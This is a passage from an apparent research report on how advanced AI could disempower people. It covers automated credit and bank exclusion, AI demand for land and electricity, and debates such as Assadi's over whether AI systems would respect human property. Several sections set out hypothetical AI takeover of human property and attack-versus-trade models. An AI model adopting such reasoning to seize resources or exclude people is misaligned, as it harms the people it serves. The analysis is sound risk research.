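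Language models bring a different problem, because they can pick up prejudice from their training text. In 2024, Donald Bowen and co-authors used several models to assess real mortgage applications, changing only the applicant's stated race. Black applicants needed a credit score about 120 points higher than white applicants to be approved at the same rate. Telling the models to avoid bias removed most of the gap. The experiment shows how much a refusal could depend on a single sentence in the instructions, though it doesn't show that lenders use language models this way.

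Losing a bank account can be worse than losing a loan, because it may block a person's wages and rent payments even when they have plenty of money. Banks use software to look for signs of money laundering, and they have good reasons to act on weak evidence. If an account earns the bank $50 a year and investigating an alert costs $400, closing the account is cheaper even if the customer is probably innocent. Closing it also removes a small risk of a very large fine.

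British banks closed about 343,000 accounts in 2021–22, up from about 45,000 five years earlier, according to Financial Conduct Authority figures released under freedom of information law. The figures don't show how many closures began with an automated alert or how many customers had done something wrong. The European Banking Authority warned in 2022 that refugees, asylum seekers and charities were among those losing access to banks.

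Customers who are cut off often can't find out why. American banks are not allowed to disclose that they have reported someone's transactions as suspicious, and British law makes it an offence to tip off a customer in ways that could harm an investigation. This secrecy protects real investigations, but it also makes a false alarm very hard to challenge.

### Legal rights against a refusal

European law offers more protection against automated refusals than most other laws do. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that software makes alone, such as refusing someone a loan, if they have legal or similarly serious effects. Companies can still make such decisions if a contract requires it, if the person explicitly consents or if another law allows it. In the first two cases, the person can contest the result, give their side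 and ask for a human to intervene.

Credit agencies used to argue that Article 22 didn't apply to them because they only supplied scores, while banks made the decisions. A woman in Germany challenged this after a bank refused her a loan and SCHUFA, the country's main credit agency, would not explain in detail how it had scored her. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily. In a 2025 case about a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month, the court added that customers can demand an understandable explanation of how their data led to the result. A company that claims trade secrecy has to show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

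A separate EU directive entitles anyone legally resident in the EU, including homeless people and asylum seekers, to a basic payment account. Banks may refuse or close one only on limited grounds and must normally give the reason in writing. But money-laundering rules override this right and are the usual reason for an unexplained closure. Britain now requires 90 days' notice and a specific explanation for most closures. This applies only to contracts made since 28 April 2026 and has exceptions for suspected crime.

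The EU's AI Act will impose duties on developers and lenders that apply even if no one complains. It classes credit scoring as high-risk, so developers will have to test accuracy, control data quality, keep logs and make human oversight possible. Lenders will have to assess the effect on people's rights, and rejected applicants will be able to ask what part the AI played. An amendment postponed these duties to 2 December 2027, as The National Law Review reported in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (2026).

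The EU AI Act covers AI that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits, but its high-risk category for credit scoring excludes fraud-detection software, which is often what freezes an account. The Act's definition of AI also leaves out programs that only follow rules written by people, so it probably would not have covered Robodebt's income averaging.

### How the schemes ended

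Courts, journalists and politicians eventually stopped the schemes in all three rich countries, but some of these institutions had first let the harm continue. The highest Dutch administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing rule for years before reversing itself in October 2019. Reporters at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws and a few persistent members of parliament exposed the scandal, and the cabinet resigned over it in January 2021. Australia's government abandoned averaging when it was about to lose a test case, and the opposition promised a public inquiry before winning the 2022 election. Michigan ended its computer-only decisions soon after claimants sued.

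Better software might have prevented many of the errors. Australian employers now report what they pay on each payday, so a modern system wouldn't need to estimate a student's fortnightly income. AI could also help people find old payslips and write appeals. But accurate data would not have made the Dutch repayment rule less harsh, and a government that wants to recover money can use the same tools to pursue more people.

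The cases show that ordinary administration can leave people without money for years, even in rich democracies. They are much weaker evidence that such exclusion could become permanent, because the victims still had votes and lawyers, and their governments could afford to compensate them.

Legal rights against automated decisions also mainly protect people whom a system has judged wrongly. If a lender's AI refuses the couple a loan because neither has a job, an explanation will only confirm the reason, and a human loan officer would probably refuse them too.

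## Could AI outbid people for energy, land and food?

Whether relative disempowerment becomes absolute depends largely on the price of necessities. Most of what economists know about how prices can shut people out comes from studying famines.

### Famine without a missing harvest

In "Poverty and Famines" (1981), the Indian economist Amartya Sen argued that people can starve even when there is enough food around them. What they can eat depends on their entitlements, Sen's term for everything they can legally obtain with what they own, grow, earn or receive. A farmer can eat the rice he grows, but a barber has to buy rice with what he earns from cutting hair. Suppose a barber gives 60 haircuts a month and four haircuts buy a kilogram of rice, so he can buy 15 kg for his family. Then the price of rice triples, which can happen even if the harvest hasn't changed. Half his customers stop coming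 because they need to save money. He now gives 30 haircuts a month and needs 12 for each kilogram, so he can buy only 2.5 kg.

Sen's main example was the Bengal famine of 1943, which killed between 800,000 and 3.8 million people. He estimated that the province's food supply that year was only about 5% below the average of the previous five years and 13% above its 1941 level, when there was no famine. But Britain was fighting Japan from Bengal, and military spending pushed up prices. Rice in Calcutta cost 13 to 14 rupees a maund (about 37 kg) in December 1942 and 37 rupees the following August. Many city workers had rising pay or subsidised rice. Farm labourers, fishermen and craftsmen in the countryside had neither, and they died in much larger numbers than peasants who grew rice.

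Several historians think Sen underestimated the shortage. Peter Bowbrick argued in 1986 that the official crop figures were too unreliable to support his conclusion. Mark Tauger later argued from research station records that a fungal disease had badly damaged the rice crop in late 1942. Cormac Ó Gráda also believes food was short, and puts much of the blame on the British government for not shipping in enough during the war. Sen replied that his theory doesn't require a full harvest, because a shortage alone cannot explain why labourers starved and landowners did not.

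If the critics are right, Bengal is a poor example of starvation amid plenty, but who went without food still depended on buying power. Their reading also suggests that outbidding is most dangerous when a necessity is physically scarce. For AI to have a similar effect, it would probably have to make food, or the land and energy needed to produce it, scarce for people.

### Machines as rival buyers

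Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways this could happen. The first is direct competition for land, energy and raw materials. A company that runs AI systems can pay as much for these resources as its systems can earn from them. If those earnings keep rising, the price of necessities could rise too, even as the economy produces more of almost everything else.

Solar developers can outbid farmers for land. An average acre of American cropland rents for about $160 a year, and developers commonly offer several times that. Most cropland is still farmed because developers want only a small part of it. If demand for electricity kept growing, developers would want more land, and food prices would have to rise until farmers could match their offers.

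Fuel for cars has already raised food prices in a similar way. The economists Michael Roberts and Wolfram Schlenker estimated in 2013 that America's ethanol mandate used about 5% of the calories in the world's maize, wheat, rice and soybeans. They predicted that this would raise the world price of those crops by about 20%, even after allowing for the leftovers from ethanol production that farmers feed to livestock. A family that spends half its income on staple food would notice that increase far more than a rich household would. The demand came from a law rather than an open market, but the effect on buyers is the same.

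Second, supply chains for human goods could wither. Suppose a dairy has fixed costs of $10 million a year and serves 100,000 households, so each has to contribute $100. If only 20,000 can still afford milk, each has to contribute $500, and the dairy may close, leaving even households with money without milk. Kulveit and colleagues expect such losses to be uneven, with food or housing becoming expensive while entertainment and virtual worlds stay cheap. But a fall in people's share of the economy would not be enough to make supply chains wither. People's spending would have to fall in absolute terms, or suppliers' costs would have to rise.

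In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Duvenaud said the dangerous period would come fairly late, after the economy has doubled enough times for some basic resource to become scarce again. He had no strong view on whether that would be land, power or something else. By then, others might see a family's acre of land as "criminally decadent", because the same land and sunlight could support millions of virtual beings.

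By a rough calculation, that could take decades or centuries, depending on how fast energy use grows. People use energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts. Solar panels covering all the land on Earth might supply around 5,000 terawatts, or 250 times as much. If energy use grew as fast as the economy does in Korinek and Suh's simulation, 18% a year, it would reach that level in about 33 years. Energy use usually grows more slowly than the economy, and nuclear power or panels in space could raise the limit. At today's growth rates, a 250-fold increase would take centuries.

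### When cheap goods make land expensive

Many people expect AI to make goods so cheap that income hardly matters. In *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, Song (2026) tests this with a model economy that has three goods: an automated good, such as software or factory products; a good in fixed supply, such as land; and a general resource that people can either consume directly or turn into automated goods. Landowners earn a scarcity rent, which is income from something whose supply cannot easily grow.

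In the formulas, q is the price of an automated good and X is the quantity people buy, so qX is total spending on automated goods. The price of using one unit of land is p, and S is the number of units. M is the total amount of the general resource, which also serves as money. β is the weight people place on land, and γ is the weight they place on z, their direct consumption of the resource.

Each person's satisfaction from land and from the resource is logarithmic, so every extra unit is worth less than the one before. Spending one more dollar on land adds β/(ps) to the satisfaction of someone who already uses s units, and spending it on the resource adds γ/z. A sensible buyer keeps shifting money until the two are equal:

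β/(ps) = γ/z, so ps = (β/γ)z

Each person therefore spends β/γ times as much on land as on direct consumption. Adding everyone together gives pS = (β/γ)Z, where Z is all direct consumption. The resource has only two uses, so whatever does not go into automated goods is left for direct consumption, and Z = M − qX. Payments for land don't use up any of the resource, because they only move it from tenants to owners. Substituting for Z gives Song's identity:

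pS = (β/γ)(M − qX)

If M and S stay the same, land becomes more expensive only when total spending on automated goods falls. When those goods get cheaper, people may buy so many more of them that total spending doesn't fall. In the following example, β equals γ, M is 100 and there are 10 units of land.

| Price of an automated good | Quantity bought | Total spending on automated goods | Price of land |
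|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 10 | 9 |
| 0.1 | 400 | 40 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 800 | 80 | 2 |

In the second row, people want little more of the automated good when it gets cheaper, so their spending on it falls from 40 to 10. They use the money they save to bid for the same 10 units of land, which raises the price of land by half. In the last row, they buy so much more of the automated good that they spend less on land, and land becomes cheaper.

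Song shows that automation by AI could raise or lower the price of land, depending on how quickly people tire of automated goods. As automation improves, land becomes more expensive if consuming 1% more lowers the value of another unit by more than 1%, and cheaper if it lowers the value by less than 1%. In Song's simulations of a 100,000-fold rise in productivity, the price of land rises from about 2.8 to 9.9 when the fall in value is 1.8%, and drops from about 3.8 to 0.05 when it is 0.6%. These figures are examples, not estimates.

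Two of the model's assumptions make it look more reassuring than it is. One is that M is fixed, but Duvenaud's scenario is about growth. If M doubles to 200 and spending on automated goods doubles from 40 to 80, the price of land also doubles, from 6 to 12. Someone whose income doubled can afford as much land as before, but someone whose income stayed the same can afford half as much, much like Sen's labourers when the price of rice rose.

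The other assumption is that making automated goods takes no land. But data centres need land and electricity, so strong demand for AI could make both more expensive. According to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. Yet AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, because people used AI more and for more demanding tasks.

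### Sharing land with AI buyers

Song also gives a formula for how much of the land each participant ends up using, once spending on automated goods is settled:

share of land use = (1 − δ) × share of purchasing power + δ × share of land owned

Here δ is β/(β + γ), the weight on land as a fraction of the sum of the two weights. Purchasing power means what someone has left after buying automated goods, not counting income from land.

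This report, not Song, applies the same formula to an economy with two groups, people and AI buyers. AI buyers could be AI systems with their own money, or companies that spend nearly everything on running more AI. Suppose both groups want land equally and δ is one half. If people own half the land and have 90% of the purchasing power, they use 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 50% = 70% of the land. If their share of purchasing power falls to 10% and they still own half the land, they use 30%.

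| People's share of land ownership | Share they use with 90% of purchasing power | Share they use with 10% of purchasing power |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 55% |
| 50% | 70% | 30% |
| 0% | 45% | 5% |

Owning land protects people quite well as a group. In the middle row, they end up owning 50% of the land and using 30%, so they rent the other 20% to AI buyers and live partly on the rent. If their other purchasing power fell to nothing, they could still use half of the land they owned, but if they also owned no land, their share would fall to zero.

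The formula also applies to individuals, and most of the danger is at that level. A couple who rent their flat and have lost their wages are in the bottom row of the table, however much land other people own. The calculation assumes that AI buyers value land as highly as people do. If AI buyers mostly wanted electricity and could put their machines anywhere, people would keep more of the land than the table shows.

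### Why people might not be outbid

High prices encourage producers to expand supply. If spending on land stays at 90 but the usable amount grows from 10 units to 15, the price falls from 9 back to 6. Nobody can make much new land, but builders can add floors and farmers can raise yields. Electricity supply can grow much more easily than the supply of land, so a permanent shortage of power seems less likely than one of good locations.

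Investors may still build too little. *AI for AI* (2026) models the electricity market in Texas, where wholesale prices rise steeply when power is short. Without new supply, data-centre demand growing at the grid operator's projected pace roughly doubles the average wholesale price within a decade. New power stations would lower the price, but each one reduces what an investor earns from the stations it already owns. The investor in the model therefore builds less and less, even as new data centres keep opening. A newcomer with no existing stations would not have this reason to hold back, so the problem is most serious where a few companies own most of the supply.

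AI could also expand in places where few people live. Wiblin argued to Duvenaud that Earth is a negligible part of the solar system, so AI systems could leave much of it to people while giving up little. Duvenaud asked who would make such a promise on behalf of every AI system and company. He compared people to monkeys in a jungle beside a growing city. A united government might protect the jungle, but without one, whoever lives next to the last few trees has a reason to cut them down. Plentiful room in space also wouldn't stop a firm that needs a site this year from building on Earth.

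Data centres in remote places on Earth can be hard to supply with power. In *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026) simulated five gigawatts of new demand at several places on the Texas grid. Without new infrastructure, about 540 times as much demand went unmet at Childress, a small town in the north, as at Houston. Building gas plants beside the data centres solved the problem at Childress for $0.64 billion a year, compared with $0.73 billion for expanding both power lines and generation. Data centres can therefore be built far from people if they have their own power plants, but those plants would still need gas, which households also use.

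Rising property prices make owners richer. About two thirds of American households own their home, and they could sell or let some of their property if AI companies bid up its price. Renters would not gain. But owners can run out of things to sell. By one estimate, about a quarter of Bengal's landholding families sold or mortgaged some or all of their rice land during the 1943 famine. Some did so to profit from high prices, but others needed the money for food.

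Finally, people need very little compared with what a huge economy could produce. One person's food provides about 120 watts on average, so eight billion people need about one terawatt, a twentieth of the energy humanity uses now. This is a strong reply on energy, but food also takes a lot of land. Crops cover about a tenth of the world's ice-free land, and livestock graze on much more. If people could afford only a thousandth of that land, farming would have to become about 100 times as productive to feed them. Indoor farms and fermentation tanks might manage that, though they would use much more energy. So whether people could be priced out of food depends a good deal on whether AI buyers ever want most of the world's land, and at the end of 2026 they are nowhere near that.

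### What data centres have done so far

The competition is already visible in electricity. The IEA found that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, 17% more than the year before. It expected them to use 950 by 2030, or around 3% of the world's electricity. In November 2026 it projected roughly 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030 under governments' stated policies, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). In 2024 data centres used about 4.5% of American electricity, but more than 20% in Virginia, where many of them are clustered.

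The best evidence on past prices suggests that data centres have not raised Americans' electricity bills, although many Americans blame them for higher bills. A simple comparison between states could mislead, because developers may choose states where they expect power to stay cheap. To avoid this problem, Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, used the length of interstate highway that a 1947 plan gave each state. Fibre-optic cables tend to follow these highways and attract data centres, and the plan should not affect today's electricity prices in any other way after controlling for population and economic output.

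Watten and colleagues estimate that a doubling of data-centre capacity lowered household electricity rates by 3.5%, with a plausible range of 1.4% to 12.1%. This implies that data-centre growth between 2019 and 2024 cut the average household's rates by about 6%. The effect is half as large when the estimate uses only data from those years. The highway plan is a fairly weak predictor of where data centres went, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the results give no sign that data centres raised household rates over the period. The study leaves out nationwide effects, such as any increase in the price of gas. Two of its three authors work for EPRI, a research institute funded largely by electricity companies.

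Demand from data centres can lower electricity prices because much of the cost of a grid is fixed. Suppose power lines and other equipment cost $100 million a year and customers use a billion kilowatt-hours, so the fixed cost is 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. If data centres use another 250 million and the existing equipment can carry the extra load, the fixed cost falls to 8 cents. If serving them requires new lines costing $50 million a year, it rises to 12 cents.

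Conditions have changed since 2024. Watten and colleagues warn that supply limits could reverse their result, and note that gas turbines are on back order and transformers are hard to get. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states, pays power stations to be available when demand peaks. The price of this capacity rose from about $29 to $270 per megawatt-day for 2025–26, and Zhou and colleagues report that data centres were the main cause of this record rise.

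Zhou and colleagues also estimated what would happen if developers completed all 371 data-centre projects announced in Texas by 2030. The projects would need 38.9 gigawatts, on a grid where existing summer demand ranges from 35 to 85 gigawatts. In the main case, household electricity would cost 1.64 cents more per kilowatt-hour from May to October. Higher wholesale prices account for 68% of the increase and new power lines for the rest. With gas plants beside the data centres, the increase would be 0.92 cents. Developers will probably cancel some projects, but this may reduce the increase less than proportionally, because just a quarter of the planned demand would cause 60% of the rise in the wholesale part of the bill.

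For a household that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month, an extra 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour adds $16.40 to the monthly bill. Most families could pay that. For the couple who had only their $240 child benefit left, it would be about 7% of their income, on top of a power bill they already couldn't afford. The effect on households depends largely on who pays for the expansion. Kansas, Michigan and Delaware have sought minimum bills or long-term contracts from large new users, so that households don't pay for power stations that data centres turn out not to need. In March 2026 seven large technology companies signed a White House pledge to protect ratepayers.

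Land has been much less of a problem. Running all the proposed Texas data centres on solar power would take very roughly a million acres, less than 1% of the state's farmland. There is no sign so far that AI has made food noticeably more expensive.

Voters have nevertheless begun to resist data centres. In November 2026, Americans voted on 41 local measures in 10 states that would restrict their construction, according to CNBC's count in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Only one town voted in favour of data centres. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) reports concerns about energy bills, land use and local control, and *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) also describes anger about pollution. A data centre that one town refuses may be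 built in the next county and can still affect wholesale prices in the first town, but the results show that communities can turn away a buyer with far more money than they have.

Sen later pointed out that functioning democracies with a free press have not had major famines, because their governments have to face voters and critics. In 1943, the people of Bengal could not vote for or against the government in London that decided how much food to ship to them.

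## Would property rights survive if their owners produced nothing?

Land and shares protect people from high prices only as long as others respect their ownership. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that Western states have allowed private property for the past two or three centuries because it was the best recipe for growth. If people stopped producing anything, taking their property would no longer reduce output. *Dos Capital* includes a remark by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky comparing legal ownership in a world of superintelligent AI to waving an index card written in crayon at the sea.

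Guive Assadi gives a detailed reply in *The case for AI property rights*. He is chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories. Assadi wants the law to let AI systems own property and earn wages, which would give them something to lose if property stopped being safe. People could no longer own the AI systems themselves, but they could still own land, chips and companies. Daniel Filan questioned Assadi for two hours in *48 - Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), an episode of AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research.

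### Why nobody confiscates Alaska

The property in Alaska, excluding what the federal government owns, is worth about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to take it, and they would easily win a war. Assadi thinks the main reason they don't is that everyone else would wonder who was next, and would work and invest less.

The seizure would be a bad deal if it made other owners even slightly afraid for their own property. American households own very roughly $186 trillion, so taking Alaska would make the other states about half a percent richer. They would lose money if the value of everything else fell by more than that. Likewise, AI systems that owned 99% of all property would lose by taking people's 1% if doing so cut the value of their own property by more than about 1%. A small share therefore has some protection, because there is little to gain by taking it, but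 only if AI systems see the seizure as a threat to themselves.

Assadi's historical evidence is war communism. Between 1918 and 1921, Russia's Bolshevik government took over industry without compensation, seized peasants' crops and suppressed private trade. Assadi told AXRP that industrial output fell by 80%, the grain harvest by 40% and urban wages by about two thirds, while Moscow and Petrograd lost almost 60% of their population. The economic historians Andrei Markevich and Mark Harrison found in 2011 that the economy had held up better in the First World War than scholars had thought, and worse in the civil war, which coincided with war communism. That fits Assadi's account, but it's hard to say how much of the damage came from confiscation and how much from the fighting.

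A bigger problem is that the Bolsheviks took property from people whose work fed the country. A peasant who expects to lose his grain sows less. A rentier, who lives on income from property and not from work, has no output to cut when his property is seized.

Japan is a closer test. From 1946, under American occupation, the government made landlords sell most of the land they rented out, at fixed prices that inflation soon made almost worthless. The share of farmland worked by tenants fell from about 46% to about 10%. The occupation also broke up the holdings of the richest industrial families, so other owners had reason to fear they would be next. Yet the economy didn't collapse, and from the mid-1950s it grew by more than 9% a year for almost two decades. The occupation may have helped convince people that the seizures were exceptional. Still, the case suggests that a country can take a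 great deal from idle owners without ruining its economy if the people who do the work keep what they earn.

### A ladder of AI systems

Assadi argues that AI systems will become idle owners too. He imagines a ladder with people at the bottom, followed by A, B and C systems, each more capable than the last. The A systems will one day be obsolete and living on their savings, so they would oppose any rule that lets the strong take from those who no longer work. The C systems might have nothing to fear, but they might still leave people alone, because the weaker systems could demand higher pay or stop working once their own property looked unsafe.

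Filan objected that productive and unproductive owners might still be treated differently. As long as the A systems did useful work, the others would have a reason to protect them but no reason to protect people. Assadi replied that the A systems would anticipate a time when they were no longer useful. He added that AI systems might even want to retire, although Filan doubted that anyone would build them to want that.

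The A systems would be at less risk if they could become B systems. Engineers can inspect an AI and could design it to be easy to upgrade, whereas the human brain did not evolve to be upgraded. Assadi asked why people could not be upgraded too, perhaps as digital copies. Filan thought this would be much harder. Progress might also stop at some physical limit, leaving the best systems permanently safe, though Assadi suspected that changing tastes and ways of organising work would still make some of them obsolete.

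Filan also pointed out that AI systems can copy themselves. Suppose the best systems do 60% of the work and weaker ones do 40%. If the best systems seized the weaker ones' computers, they could use them to run more copies of themselves, whereas the rest of America could not fill Alaska with copies of its best workers. Assadi answered that the weaker systems could wreck their own computers first, and that small, cheap models might always be the best choice for simple jobs. It is unclear how well the strongest systems could protect computers from sabotage.

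### Ants, ice cream and wives

People don't trade with ants or respect their property, and AI systems might be just as far ahead of people. Assadi, following the AI researcher Katja Grace, thinks people would gladly pay ants to clean the insides of pipes if ants could understand the offer. Unlike ants, people can understand offers. They can also keep their property without understanding how a more powerful party works. Amazon, for example, doesn't take the cart of a man selling ice cream on a beach, even though he knows little about how Amazon organises its business.

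Filan replied that animals seem to understand not wanting to be killed, and people kill them anyway. He said that if the ladder argument worked, people would spare pigs to set a good example for AI. Assadi answered that animals don't follow a rule against killing either. He added that most people have never considered how AI might judge them, whereas AI systems will know from the start that better ones are coming.

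The fear of being next also depends on AI systems being unsure of one another. If they could simulate each other's decisions accurately, they might agree to take everything people own and then stop. *On owning galaxies*, which predicts that human property rights will disappear, suggests that AI systems might respect one another's property under agreements that exclude people. Assadi doubts that AI systems could coordinate this well, because neural networks are hard to understand, even for the networks themselves, and rational parties still hide information and break promises when their interests change.

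But excluding one group from property rights doesn't require perfect coordination. Under English common law, a wife's money and movable goods belonged to her husband until Parliament changed the rules in 1870 and 1882. England was well known for secure property throughout, and men could support the rule without fear of losing their own property because they could never become wives. AI systems would have less reason to fear a rule against humans than a rule against idle owners, since they might become idle but will not become human. Much therefore depends on whether they class people as idle owners or as humans. Assadi expects people and AI systems to work together in the same organisations for a long time, which would blur the distinction between them. He also thinks that denying AI systems any rights would sharpen it, as slavery did between enslaved and free people.

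### Tasmanians, Cherokees and partial losses

Assadi argues that even conquerors seldom take everything. Some Indian royal houses, for example, kept their lands throughout British rule. He considers Tasmania the clearest exception. British settlers arrived in 1803 and fought a war with the island's Aboriginal people, and the colonial government then moved about 200 survivors to Flinders Island. Only 47 were left when that settlement closed in 1847. Assadi attributes this total loss to an enormous gap in technology and the lack of a shared property system. Filan points out that the gap between AI and people may eventually be as large. Assadi agrees, but expects AI and people to have shared a property system for a long time by then.

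Parts of Assadi's account are doubtful. He says the settlers had no Tasmanian authorities to negotiate with, but the historian Henry Reynolds has argued that Aboriginal leaders agreed to leave in return for promises that the government broke. Assadi also calls the Tasmanians basically extinct, although they have many living descendants.

The Cherokees are a better test of whether a shared system protects the weaker side. They had treaties with the United States, modern farms and a written constitution, and in 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on their land. The government expelled them anyway in 1838, and about a quarter of them died. Assadi calls this policy irrational because it taught other tribes not to trust American promises, which may be true, but that didn't stop the government from carrying it out.

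Filan worried that one such mistake could start a chain reaction, since taking property becomes easier to justify once someone has done it. He suggested that each AI might have a 0.5% chance of trying to take property. If 200 systems decided independently, the chance of at least one trying would be 1 − 0.995^200, or about 63%. Assadi hopes AI systems would police one another.

The two also discussed partial expropriation. Before the removals, President Jefferson wanted tribes to take up modern farming, which needed perhaps a tenth as much land, and to give up most of the rest in what Assadi calls a semi-coerced sale. Assadi considers this plan economically rational, though not necessarily just. His argument therefore doesn't rule out people losing most of what they own. He also expects future wars and revolutions in which some people lose property.

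Assadi puts the chance of extinction or human slavery at roughly 5% to 10% if AI systems have property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't. Much of the remaining risk comes from a single AI, or a tightly coordinated group, that quickly outgrows the rest of the economy. Such a system wouldn't need anyone else's work and would face no stronger AI.

### What happens when people have nothing to sell

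Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, also want AI systems to have property and contract rights, but their argument relies on trade instead of fear. Their model starts with each side choosing whether to attack the other. If neither attacks, each gets 3,000 points. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 instead of 3,000.

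A promise not to attack would not help, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack. But courts can enforce small bargains, such as computing power in exchange for a vaccine. If each exchange is worth 3 points to each side, 1,667 exchanges are worth more than a successful attack.

This assumes that a gain far in the future is worth as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein say that dropping the assumption would just mean more exchanges, but that isn't quite right. If each exchange is worth a fraction d less than the one before, an endless series is worth 3/d points, which is more than 5,000 only if d is below 0.06%. With one exchange a day, that means valuing a gain about 20% less for each year of delay. An AI that could earn 30% a year on what it seized would do better to attack. The points are invented, but there is a limit whatever numbers one chooses.

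Full automation makes the problem much worse. If it reduced the gain from each exchange to 0.03 points, trade would keep the peace only if AI systems discounted the future by less than about 0.2% a year. Salib and Goldstein accept that their scheme fails once people have nothing to offer. People could still sell land and other resources, but only until they had none left.

Until then, Salib and Goldstein rely on Noah Smith's argument that a shortage of chips could keep human work valuable. If AI systems were short of energy instead, they would do the work themselves and have a strong incentive to seize the power supply. In either case, safety depends on how much people's work is worth compared with what they own. Someone who bakes two cents' worth of bread an hour on land worth a million dollars has something to trade, but that trade gives others very little reason to leave the land alone.

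Assadi told Filan that his own version doesn't need AI systems to hire anyone. That makes it more relevant to full automation, but also almost entirely dependent on the fear of being next to lose property.

### Losing property legally

AI systems that fear losing their own property next have less reason to oppose rules that apply to all owners than rules that single out people. Suppose a government taxes all property at 3% of its value each year. AI systems whose capital earns 20% still grow by 17% a year. A family whose land earns 2% loses 1% a year, and more if it also has to live on the income. Because the law treats them equally, the tax sets no precedent that a fast-growing AI needs to worry about. Obsolete AI systems living on modest returns would have reason to object, and they might be people's best allies.

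Ordinary charges can have the same effect. Suppose a retired teacher has $600,000 in funds that earn 5% a year after inflation, and spends $24,000 a year. Her savings grow slowly. If a fund manager then takes 1% of the balance each year and a wealth tax takes 1.5%, her return falls to 2.5% and the money runs out after about 40 years.

Inflation mostly hurts people who own cash, bonds or fixed pensions. During the German hyperinflation of 1923, borrowers paid off mortgages with nearly worthless notes, and the courts allowed this for most of that time. A 1925 law restored 25% of the original value of most mortgages but only 2.5% of most government bonds. Many middle-class savers lost nearly everything, while people who owned factories and houses kept them. Shares and land give some protection against inflation, although land is easier to tax than shares.

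*On owning galaxies* suggests that an advanced AI could get people to sign away their property in a legally binding way. Courts can cancel contracts that involve fraud or gross unfairness, and people could ask their own AI to read the small print, but these defences depend on how reliable the courts and that AI are. *Keeping capital is the challenge* adds that owners might be unable to prove what they own if AI made convincing forged records easy to produce. Digital signatures would help, because a forger can't produce one without the owner's secret key, but thieves can steal keys.

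Governments can also change what ownership means. From 1887, the United States divided much of the land that tribes held in common into individual plots and sold most of the land it called surplus. Many of the new owners later sold their plots or lost them over unpaid taxes. Tribal land shrank from about 138 million acres to 48 million by 1934, mostly through legal procedures.

Some writers trust existing institutions to cope with AI. *Give AIs a stake in the future* points out that lawmakers in 1780 could not have imagined Apple, yet the American government still governs it. But Apple needs human employees and customers, which gives it reasons to obey the law that an independent AI company might not have.

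### The English enclosures

The English enclosures are a test of how well a lawful process protects weaker owners. Many villages once farmed large open fields in scattered strips, and villagers often grazed animals or gathered fuel on common land. Between 1604 and 1914, Parliament passed more than 5,200 acts that replaced these arrangements with private, fenced plots. The acts enclosed about 6.8 million acres, or a fifth of England, and most were passed between 1750 and 1830.

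Landowners usually started the process by petitioning Parliament, which generally wanted consent from the owners of at least three quarters of the land by value. A few large owners could therefore outvote the rest of the village. Commissioners then surveyed the land, heard claims and gave people with legal rights compact plots in exchange.

Villagers who used the common by custom, without a legal right, often got nothing. If a labourer rented a cottage that came with grazing rights, the compensation normally went to the landlord. Small owners got land, but they had to fence it and help pay the legal costs. A square plot of 10 acres needs about three times as much fencing per acre as one of 100 acres. Many small owners sold their land. Michael Turner found that the number of owners in Buckinghamshire changed little, but new owners replaced many of the earlier ones.

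Historians disagree about how much labourers lost from the enclosure of common land. Jane Humphries and Jeanette Neeson argue that the commons gave many poor families some independence. By some estimates, the milk from one cow could be worth almost half a labourer's yearly wages. But Leigh Shaw-Taylor found that few labourers in lowland England still had the right to graze a cow by the time of enclosure. If he is right, a minority suffered a large loss, while most labourers lost smaller things such as fuel.

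The size of the benefits is disputed too. Robert Allen concluded in 1982 that eighteenth-century enclosure mainly moved income from farmers to landowners and did little to raise output. More recently, Leander Heldring, James Robinson and Sebastian Vollmer compared parishes across England and found that enclosure raised crop yields but made landownership more unequal.

The law thus protected documented property much better than customary ways of making a living. In an automated economy, company shares would be more like title deeds, while jobs and welfare benefits would be more like customary grazing rights. The enclosures are also evidence against Assadi's view that owners protect others because they fear being next. Large landowners got their neighbours' customary rights abolished, and their own property became more secure. Villagers who lost the commons could still sell their labour, and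 industrial wages eventually made their descendants much richer. People whose labour had no value could not recover in this way.

### What each side would have to show

Assadi would have to show that AI systems expect to become idle, can't avoid this through upgrades and would see idle people as in the same position. Researchers could start testing this in simulated economies where AI agents can vote to take property from participants that no longer produce anything. If the agents protected idle AI systems but not idle people, that would be strong evidence against him. But current models learned from human writing, so they might repeat human attitudes to property.

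Those who expect confiscation would have to explain how AI systems could take people's property without making one another fear for their own, and why the systems would bother if people owned only a small share of all property. Saying that AI systems would be more intelligent than people doesn't explain either.

Those who expect lawful erosion would have to show that taxes and other charges would shrink people's property faster than its returns replaced it. Whether they would depends on what people own. Someone with shares in fast-growing AI companies could pay the 3% charge indefinitely, while someone who owned only a house would eventually have to sell it.

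## Would governments keep supporting people whose work they no longer need?

People with no wages and little property would depend on public support, the last of the four channels. A government could in principle tax the AI economy and pay everyone a good income, but whether it would keep doing so for decades depends on why governments support people.

### Soldiers, workers and taxpayers

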